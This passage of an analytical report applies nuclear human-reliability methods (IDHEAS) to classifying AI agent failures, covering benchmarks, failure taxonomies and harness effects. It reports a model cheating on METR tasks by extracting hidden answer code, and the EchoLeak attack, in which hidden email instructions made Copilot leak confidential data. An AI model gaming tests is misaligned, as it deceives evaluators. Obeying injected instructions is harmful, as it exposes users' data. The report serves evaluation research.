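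The NRC is therefore collecting worked examples from its inspection reviews, event reviews and plant models. Analysts who start from the same example will probably agree more often, but they could agree on values that are wrong. The NRC would still need to check the shared values against performance data.

Industry groups have also run studies with IDHEAS-ECA and presented them to the committee's subcommittee on risk assessment. Peters reported that both industry and NRC users had praised the method, and he called the software very easy to use. He also said IDHEAS-ECA could handle every NRC application, including medical events and the transport of spent fuel. User satisfaction may explain why people adopt the method, but it isn't evidence that their estimates agree or that the method works in such different settings.

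### A language model applies the method

One experiment offers different evidence about how much an analyst has to know. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic language model, to write two accounts of a steam generator tube rupture. One was straightforward, and the other added equipment failures and a smaller crew. The model received no plant data or procedures. It then analyzed both scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts, identified in the acknowledgments as J. Xing and J.Y. Chang, who helped develop the method, annotated the analysis.

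The scenarios were technically coherent. In the complex one, for example, a steam valve stuck open, and the control room received realistic indications of its position. Some details may not have belonged together, such as two pressure settings that might come from different plant designs.

The analysis was less successful. The model defined human failure events without first producing the required scenario narrative, timeline or task analysis. It named "dominant failure modes" although it had not calculated any human error probabilities. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's probabilities would have resembled an expert's.

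Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that the model mixed up different HRA methods. Their main example is that it used "teamwork" instead of "interteam coordination". But "teamwork" was the term in the 2019 draft of IDHEAS-G, so the model may have been repeating an older version of the same method. It also referred to a failure mode "D1", which is the label for a step of detection in IDHEAS-G. Its "positive" ratings for context factors look more like they came from another method, since SPAR-H gives credit for good conditions and IDHEAS-ECA does not.

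A checklist could catch a missing timeline or an outdated term, but other corrections depended on knowledge that is harder to write down. The model listed six failure events. The reviewers said analysts would normally treat cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as one action, because each affects the other, and they considered two more events already part of that action. They also rejected cues that appeared before the reactor shut down, because a PRA typically credits only cues named in the procedures.

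For stopping safety injection, the reviewers said that the model had left out action execution and that errors of understanding and decisionmaking were negligible. The NRC's working group had found the guidance unclear on when to exclude understanding and decisionmaking. The developers could judge this from experience, but another analyst working from the guidance might judge it differently.

The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the method, because no human analysts did the same task for comparison. It also tested only one model, and Hildebrandt and Arigi do not describe giving it the NRC's guidance. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may perform differently. A repeat could give the guidance to a current model and to several analysts new to IDHEAS-ECA. Mistakes that the model and the analysts both made would point to gaps in the guidance.

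## How evidence about AI failures is organized today

AI developers mostly organize their evidence by benchmark, a fixed set of test questions on which a model gets an average score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a US mathematics competition. A user can't predict from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The score is also a poor guide to how the model will do on other mathematics tests.

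A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Zhou and colleagues on the ADeLe team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the questions measured. The highest match was 40 percent, for SciBench, a set of science problems, and nine benchmarks scored zero. Each score appears to be the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. The standard is strict because the team expects a benchmark to cover a wide range of difficulty in any ability its designers say it measures.

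*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests on three language models. For each of ten abilities, the researchers identified the parameters that mattered most, disabled them, and measured the effect on ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks drew on several abilities, and datasets with similar labels relied on different mixtures of abilities.

Scores also become less informative as models improve. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75 percent, but OpenAI's o1 scored 84 percent on the resulting collection. As scores rise, faulty questions may account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Quality checks cut the collection from 21,996 questions to 16,108, but some faults were hard to confirm. A person who reviewed 50 questions whose reference answers GPT-4o had rated 1 out of 5 for accuracy agreed with 32 percent of the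 ratings, disagreed with 6 percent and was uncertain about the rest.

### Rating tasks by their demands

Zhou and colleagues rate each question in a benchmark instead of the benchmark as a whole. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and are the closest counterpart to the IDHEAS functions. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate value gives the chance that a guess would fail, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

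Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and each level is meant to be about ten times as demanding as the one below in terms of how few people could meet it. By definition, a random group of 1,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one who can answer a level-3 question, which implies that about 3 people in 1,000 can. (The paper assigns a question the highest level that meets this condition. It must mean the lowest, because a larger group always has a better chance.)

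GPT-4o assigned the levels using a written description and three examples for each, so they are not based on testing people. One of the paper's illustrations suggests that the calibration is loose. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues say this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that about 3 people in 10,000 could pass, but most schoolchildren do. The ratings may still put questions in a useful order, but a 4 on one scale may not be as demanding as a 4 on another.

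Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They used an agreement index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they differ as much as random choices would. The index averaged 0.83 among the humans before they settled their differences, and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. Agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression. On a six-level scale, 0.86 means two raters typically differ by about 0.9 of a level. That is good agreement for a rating scale, but a whole level is supposed to represent a tenfold difference.

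To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural science and averaged 62 percent on the selected questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40 percent but leave the ability score at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

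Ability scores above 5 are less certain because few questions in the collection are that hard, so the curve has to extend beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues control its shape by assuming that every model fails completely at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit.

### How well the ratings predict success

The most useful test is whether the ratings can predict results on tasks not used to fit the prediction. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and its guessing value. They compared it with two classifiers that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

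The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), averaged over the models with more weight on the accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5.

| What the classifier had to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
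|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new material, where the fine-tuned model could no longer rely on the wording typical of a particular test. Their predicted success rates were also closer to the observed rates on unseen benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.037, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned model.

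Prediction got worse for the strongest models. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. Newer and stronger models would presumably make the problem worse until someone adds harder questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* article, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. This may misread the AUROC, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. The AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama, and on unseen tasks it was 0.85 and 0.84. Even a true accuracy of 88 percent would need to be compared with the 71 percent achieved by always predicting success for GPT-4o.

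These results also don't show how much the cognitive scales contribute to predictability. Zhou and colleagues expect length, unfamiliarity and ease of guessing to account for an important part of it, and none of these is a cognitive function. They report that the six most informative of the 19 values predict almost as well as the full set. Other researchers have reused the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller test sets, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on them to measure a model's propensities as well as its abilities.

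The questions in ADeLe are text with a single correct answer. Predicting the success of agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, may require other information. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks and finds that predictions improve when they use the state of the code repository and the tests as well as the problem statement. It also finds that an agent's ability is the sum of two independent parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it. If so, a good scaffold raises every model's ability by the same amount.

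*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite for agents that analyze data. Dividing the work among several agents worsened results at 18 of 19 levels of task demand for agents that tended to investigate at length, but improved them at all 19 levels for agents that tended to answer too early. The agent's habits determined whether dividing the work helped, and task demand affected at most the size of the effect. A record that described only the task would not have shown this difference between agents.

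### Inferring abilities from scores across models

Factor analysis starts from the scores instead of the questions. Researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a few hidden factors that would explain which scores rise and fall together.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the sample was 29 models, that comprehension explained the most shared variance (33 percent), and that it correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor that explained 66 percent of the variance in their benchmarks.

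Later studies have found different numbers of factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compared statistical models with one to twelve latent skills and chose the one with four. The ADeLe Team cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variance.

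The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to the changing mix of models and benchmarks. If every model in the sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability produces no differences in the scores and can't appear as a factor. One that every model lacked could appear a year later, once some models have gained it. Burnell and colleagues had already warned that their result depended on the tasks they included.

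Models can also differ in ways that a general factor doesn't capture. In the 2026 study, each benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. A loading of 0.76 leaves 42 percent of the benchmark's variance unexplained. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that models with similar rankings in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, could have clearly different skill profiles.

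The method has a more basic limit for organizing failures. A single factor shows that scores rise together across models, but it gives little evidence about whether two errors by the same model have the same cause. Larger and better-trained models improve at many things at once, much as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies even though foot size doesn't affect vocabulary.

### Coding what went wrong in agents' records

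An agent leaves a trace, a record of its actions and the results its tools returned. Investigators can read a trace much as the Halden researchers studied a crew's response, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) explains why they should. If a file is missing at the end of a task, the agent may have tried to write it and failed, or something else may have gone wrong. The two faults need different corrections but produce the same final score.

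The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they analyzed 150 traces with expert annotators and identified 14 failure modes in three categories. Several other schemes classify the same kinds of failure differently.

| Scheme | Main categories |
|---|---|
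| MAST | System design; misalignment between agents; task verification |
| *TRAIL* (2025) | Reasoning; planning and coordination; system execution |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) | Reasoning; control flow; action |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) | Six kinds of planning error, including misunderstood goals, faulty logic and misused tools |
| *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) | Stages of working together, including grounding, querying and integration |

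Different schemes can put the same AI failure in different categories. When an agent stops too early, *Diagnosing with Insights* treats this as a failure of control flow, *Agent Planning Benchmark* as a planning error, and MAST as a failure of verification and termination. Adding up the counts from the three schemes therefore requires going back to the traces.

Even a single scheme leaves room for interpretation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures by teams of forecasting agents. Two fitted MAST's failure modes, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, did not map cleanly onto any of them. Papers also explain MAST's headings differently. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links "system design issues" to the task and role descriptions given to each agent, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) illustrates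 them with poor task routing and competition for resources.

Annotators can still agree closely. Experts working on the MAST taxonomy reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure doesn't cover the labels in the published dataset, which a language model assigned to 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested its categories more thoroughly. Annotators first described errors in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy, and 93 percent of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels. When they used the taxonomy, two annotators' labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones (the labels both used, divided by the labels either used). These figures convert to about 0.90 and 0.84 on another measure, F1. The automatic labeler's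 F1 scores against the final human labels were 0.91 and 0.84, so it agreed with those labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Automatic labeling is less dependable elsewhere. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, but the models differed in the detailed type of failure they assigned. It also found that 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. A count based on error messages would therefore miss most failures. A practitioner quoted in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguished output that breaks a format from output that "looks correct but is logically wrong".

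Researchers also differ on which errors to count. *Aegis* (2025) examined 142 failed traces and coded only the first subtask that went wrong, to avoid counting one early mistake many times. It left out mistakes that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome. Such a record can't show how often an agent makes and corrects mistakes, and an HRA database that omits corrected errors has the same limit.

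Most of these counts cover failures but not the number of attempts, so they have the same limitation as rankings of accident causes. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, 10 of them because the agents agreed on a wrong answer. If better tools reduce the failures to 20 but those 10 remain, the share due to false agreement doubles from 25 to 50 percent, although false agreement is no more common than before. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that false agreement made up a larger share of failed debates when agents had tools, a pattern that might have arisen in this way.

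### Whether the categories lead to repairs

A good taxonomy should help engineers choose a repair that works, but there is little evidence on this. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an early version of the MAST study, in which the researchers tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and coordinating them better, but neither was enough. According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, Cemri and colleagues also argued that better models would not remove all the failures, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable. Rerunning the same tasks with current models would test that prediction.

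The 2026 study of communication failures found that giving agents better evidence reduced failures, while changing the structure of the team mainly changed the type of failure. It also found that the initial mistake was often less important than the failure to correct it. Agents kept their original answer even after receiving corrections or new evidence during a discussion. This suggests that checking the evidence before the agents agree is more useful than adding another round of debate.

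Other projects feed the categories back to the agent. *PreFlect* (2026) had a language model condense many diagnoses into a short list, which people then edited down to three planning errors: checking constraints too little, choosing the wrong tool, and reading content superficially. The agent uses this list to review a plan before acting. An experiment to show that the categories themselves help would have to compare this agent with one given only a general instruction to check its plan. If both improved equally, the improvement would be due to the extra review.

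### Borrowing the map of human abilities

Some researchers take their categories from the study of human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt human tests to AI systems and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent.

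A combined score can hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies how heavily weak abilities count. If a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The right average depends on the work. A system that can't remember instructions will fail at most long tasks however well it reasons, but weak spatial reasoning may not matter to someone who uses the system to edit text.

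Google DeepMind proposed a different set of cognitive abilities in March 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has its own scales, on which experts assign the levels. The ADeLe Team objects that the OECD's levels aren't based on experimental results, and that DeepMind's proposal has no general scales and so can't explain or predict performance well. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) defines an ability by a performance test. For example, a system counts as combining text and images only if it does better with both than with either alone.

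None of these frameworks comes from human reliability analysis. Researchers who have connected IDHEAS with AI have mostly used it to study people. *KRAIL* (2024) uses language models to estimate human error probabilities from IDHEAS-DATA, and *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) uses the database in a risk analysis of people working with AI in industrial plants. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) also discusses how AI could improve estimates of human error, for instance by updating them as an operator's workload changes.

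### Do human categories fit models?

The main objection to these borrowings is that a test validated on people may measure something else in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evidence from human test-takers, however good, can't settle whether it does. A person who answers a hard physics question probably understands some physics, while a model may have seen the question during training. A model's score may also depend on the prompt, tools and memory that the tester provides, so it is unclear whose ability the score measures.

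Even researchers who favor cognitive categories modify the human list. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI, and added a scale for how unusual a question is, partly to detect memorized answers. The human categories also come from differences among people, while the differences among models change with each generation, as the shifting number of factors shows.

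*Benchmark Profiling*, however, offers some evidence from inside the models. If disabling the parameters tied to one ability harms some benchmarks more than others, that ability corresponds at least roughly to something in the model. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found also partly matched an earlier classification of the tasks by the skills they seemed to need. But their study covered only 29 models, and later analyses did not reproduce the factors.

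The strongest evidence is that the demand ratings predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than both text-based methods did. This supports describing tasks in terms of human abilities, but it doesn't require a model to have a separate faculty for logic or attention. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories matters little, provided that researchers test how well the categories predict each model's results and keep those that predict well.

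## Arranging AI failure evidence by cognitive function

The closest published proposal for applying IDHEAS to AI is the framework for investigating incidents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Following the NRC's 2017 at-power report, the framework sorts an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. For example, a coding assistant adding Stripe payments to a web application might overlook code that already exists (observation), fail to realize that subscriptions need recurring billing (understanding), build its own card form when Stripe offers a safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

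Ezell and colleagues want to explain incidents, so their framework has no error rates. It also has no function for coordination between agents. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) connects the weaknesses of generative agents to established human safety errors. The consultancy Human Reliability suggests extending SHERPA, an older error-analysis method, to systems that combine people and machines. Nobody appears to have published an AI counterpart of an IDHEAS-DATA table, with errors and attempts listed by function. The table below combines five published results in a new illustration.

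### Five results in one table

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. In 68 runs, evidence against the agents' mistaken belief appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in 7.

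The diagnosis entry uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the nonprofit ARC Prize gives to models without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays. Most often, the models saw what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but the model never combined the two actions to reproduce the target pattern.

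Two entries come from studies of AI agents following procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* compares a single agent with a team of agents on a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a nuclear reactor.

The last entry is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ezell and colleagues use as a case study. Hidden instructions in an email could make this office assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it.

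The agent's visible output determines the cognitive function assigned to each entry. If the agent never mentions a warning that was in its input, the failure is in detection. If it mentions the warning but draws the wrong conclusion, the failure is in understanding. If it draws the right conclusion but acts against it, the failure is in decisionmaking.

| Task | Function that failed | Errors and opportunities | Context | Other factors and uncertainty | What the entry gives |
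|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing evidence against a mistaken belief | Detection | 41 in 68 runs | Teams of agents answering questions or programming | Failed runs only; a language model classified them | Upper bound |
| Working out the rules of a new game | Understanding | 160 replays, with no count for each type of error | No instructions | Models also mistook the games for ones they knew | Cause |
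| Following aircraft emergency procedures | Several | 557 in about 876 episodes | Simulated cockpit | Four models with very different failure rates | Rate for a whole episode |
| Shutting down and restarting a reactor | Several | About 881 in 2,600 steps for one agent, 560 in 2,600 for a team | 26-step procedure with 66 control actions | Agents may never have reached some steps | Upper bound for each step |
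| Handling an email with hidden instructions | Understanding or decisionmaking | Unknown | Copilot had access to the inbox | No public activity logs | Cause |

The figure for noticing evidence is an upper bound because Wang and colleagues left successful runs out of their sample. An agent that notices contrary evidence and corrects its mistake is more likely to succeed. Among all runs with such evidence, the share in which agents never mention it is therefore probably below 60 percent (41 of 68).

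The cockpit benchmark gives a true failure rate, but only for whole episodes. Its published success rates and its total of 557 failures are consistent with 219 episodes for each of four models. The best model, qwen3.7-max, would then have failed 90 times and the worst, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 192 times, so the average failure rate of 64 percent describes neither. Each episode also requires several cognitive functions, which can make it hard to assign a failure to one of them. In one episode, qwen3.7-max read an electrical-fire warning and, on the next turn, submitted its work as finished. It had detected the warning, so the failure was in understanding or decisionmaking, but the record doesn't show which. The same doubt arose about the Halden crews that had the level trends on display and carried on.

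The game replays and EchoLeak can only suggest causes. Ezell and colleagues consider two explanations for EchoLeak. Copilot may not have distinguished the email's hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be a failure of understanding, or it may have identified them and complied anyway, which would be a failure of decisionmaking. Even with full logs, one demonstrated attack would not show how often such emails succeed.

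*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) attributes 48 of 170 unsafe agent episodes to weak reasoning about authority and 40 to pressure from an attacker. These counts, like counts of accident causes, don't show which cause is more dangerous.

### Separating a mixed result

In the reactor study, the single agent completed 66.12 percent of the work and the team 78.46 percent, over 100 trials each. Both figures are consistent with a share of 2,600 steps, 26 in each trial, but not with a share of 100 whole trials, which would be a whole percentage. If the figures count steps, the single agent left 881 undone and the team 560.

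An undone step is not necessarily an error, because one error may end a trial and leave many later steps undone. Suppose that every trial stops at the first error and that each step has the same error probability, *p*. The expected number of completed steps per trial is then

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)²⁶

The single agent completed an average of 17.19 steps, which gives a *p* of about 0.032, and the team completed 20.40, which gives about 0.019. If the agents instead attempted every step regardless of earlier errors, the rates would be 0.34 and 0.22. The same published percentages therefore fit error rates that differ by a factor of about ten. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how many steps the agents attempted.

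The comparison between the single agent and the team also helps to separate coordination from the other functions. A single agent has nobody to coordinate with, so its failures must come from the first four functions. (IDHEAS might treat the team as one crew and file its communication under those four as well. Here each agent counts as a separate team because it works from its own inputs.) Let *a* be the probability that a step in the team's trials fails through one of the first four functions, and *t* the probability that it fails through coordination. If every undone step counts as a failure and the two are independent, then

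1 − (1 − a)(1 − t) = 0.215

Neither *a* nor *t* can exceed 0.215. The single agent's rate was 0.339, so working as a team cut failures in the first four functions by at least 36 percent. If coordination failed on 5 percent of steps, *a* would be 0.174, about half the single agent's rate.

The study's categories could narrow this range. The study defines a failure called "rejection deadlock", which, judging by its name, is a problem between agents. It also reports that the team's mechanisms prevented some kinds of failure but introduced others. Dividing the number of steps lost to deadlock by the number of steps attempted would give an estimate of *t*. Without that count, assigning equal shares to the functions would be a guess, as it was for diagnosis and decisionmaking in the NRC's data.

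### What counts as a failure

Human error probabilities and AI failure rates both depend on the criterion for success. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

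GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

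A record should count cheating separately from success and failure. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are failures and 20 are cheats. The failure rate is 50 percent if cheats count as failures, 30 percent if they count as successes, and 37.5 percent if they are left out. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate any of these rates, which they couldn't do from one rate alone.

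Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job should count it, because the agent didn't do the work as instructed. Someone worried about what the model could do with harmful intent shouldn't treat a successful exploit as evidence of inability. HuREX and a PRA differ on a similar choice, since HuREX counts unsafe acts and a PRA counts failures.

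Some failures originate outside the agent. Wang and colleagues drew most of their runs from a dataset that includes 58 failed runs by a team of agents called Magentic-One. Searching the full dataset, they found that the model provider's content filter had caused an error that stopped 26 of the 58 runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labeled the dataset attributed each of these failures to an agent, and in 21 cases they chose a different agent from the one whose request the filter had blocked. A PRA would list such a fault as an equipment failure and exclude it from the human error probability.

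### What counts as context

Results for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, show how much the surrounding software can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports them under two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, and four appear below.

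| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness, so a fair comparison uses scores from the same row. The scores also measure how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people. The gap between a score and 100 percent is therefore not an error rate, but it can stand in for one to show how an IDHEAS weight would work.

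At maximum effort, the gap is 37.3 points under the Standard harness and 1.4 under the Provider Adapter, so the weight for losing the hidden reasoning and condensed history would be 37.3 / 1.4, or about 27. With no reasoning, it would be 20. At high effort it would be 452, which is useless as a weight because the gap under the Provider Adapter, the denominator, is only 0.1 points.

The two conditions also interact. Lowering the effort from maximum to low widens the gap from 1.4 to 2.0 points under the Provider Adapter. If this effect and that of the Standard harness were additive, the combined gap would be 37.9 points. Multiplying the weights predicts 53.3, but the observed gap is 82.5. This may be because a model that reasons little in each turn depends more on information retained from earlier turns. But that doesn't explain why the score under the Standard harness is higher with no reasoning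 than with low effort.

OpenAI had already tested the effect of memory on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The post recommends OpenAI's programming interface, so the company has a commercial interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with it.

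GPT-5.6 Sol's gap fell from 86.7 to 61.7 points, which gives a weight of 1.4, compared with 27 for Astra. Comparing scores instead of gaps reverses the order, because the settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6. The two tests used different sets of games, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, an analyst could assume that the effect has the same direction in another model, but not the same size.

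Leaving out the context can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score rather than thirteen.

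ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. To estimate how often a deployed agent will fail, an analyst should use results from the harness closest to the one in deployment.

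### A prediction that could fail

Cognitive functions are worth recording only if they help to predict something. IDHEAS gives the same condition different weights for different functions, so a fair test would check whether a condition's effect on AI agents also varies by function.

Suppose an agent monitors a simulated cooling system through a long text log. For detection questions, it has to find a particular warning from about twenty turns earlier. For understanding questions, it has to identify the fault that explains readings spread over the past twenty turns. Researchers choose questions of each kind that the agent gets wrong 20 percent of the time when it keeps its earlier reasoning. They then test the agent on new questions of the same difficulty with and without that reasoning, keeping the whole log visible both times.

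Discarding the agent's reasoning should multiply failures by at least 1.4 for understanding and by less than 1.2 for detection, because the agent can look up an old warning in the log but has to rebuild an interpretation it has lost. The 1.4 comes from GPT-5.6 Sol and is only a rough guide, because OpenAI changed two memory settings at once. If the true multipliers are 1.4 for understanding and 1 for detection, about 1,000 independent questions in each of the four conditions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

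If detection and understanding failures rise by a similar factor, distinguishing between them has added nothing for this condition. If detection failures rise more, the scheme's prediction was wrong. The researchers should also compare the scheme's predictions with those of a simpler model that uses only the length of the log and the agent's overall success rate, because classifying every failure isn't worth the effort unless it gives better predictions than that model.

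### Where models differ from people

People's basic mental capacities change little from decade to decade, so the NRC can still learn something from error rates recorded in the 1970s. AI models change much faster. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, so a table of base error probabilities estimated from GPT-5.5's errors would be of little use for Astra.

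One reply is to record the exact model version and let old rates expire. Researchers can also rerun a model far more easily than they can bring licensed crews back to a simulator, so for many AI tasks, testing the model itself would be better than pooling data from other models. Still, each of Astra's harness and effort settings cost about $17,000 to $50,000 to test. Pooling may therefore be most useful for expensive tests and for rare conditions that testers can't easily reproduce.

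Repeated runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The reactor study's 2,600 steps come from one 26-step procedure repeated 100 times. If the outcomes of different trials on the same step had a correlation of 0.5, 100 trials of a step would be worth only 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about two, independent trials for predicting performance on other procedures. All 2,600 attempts would be worth about 51, and the margin of error on the single agent's rate would grow from about 2 percentage points to 13.

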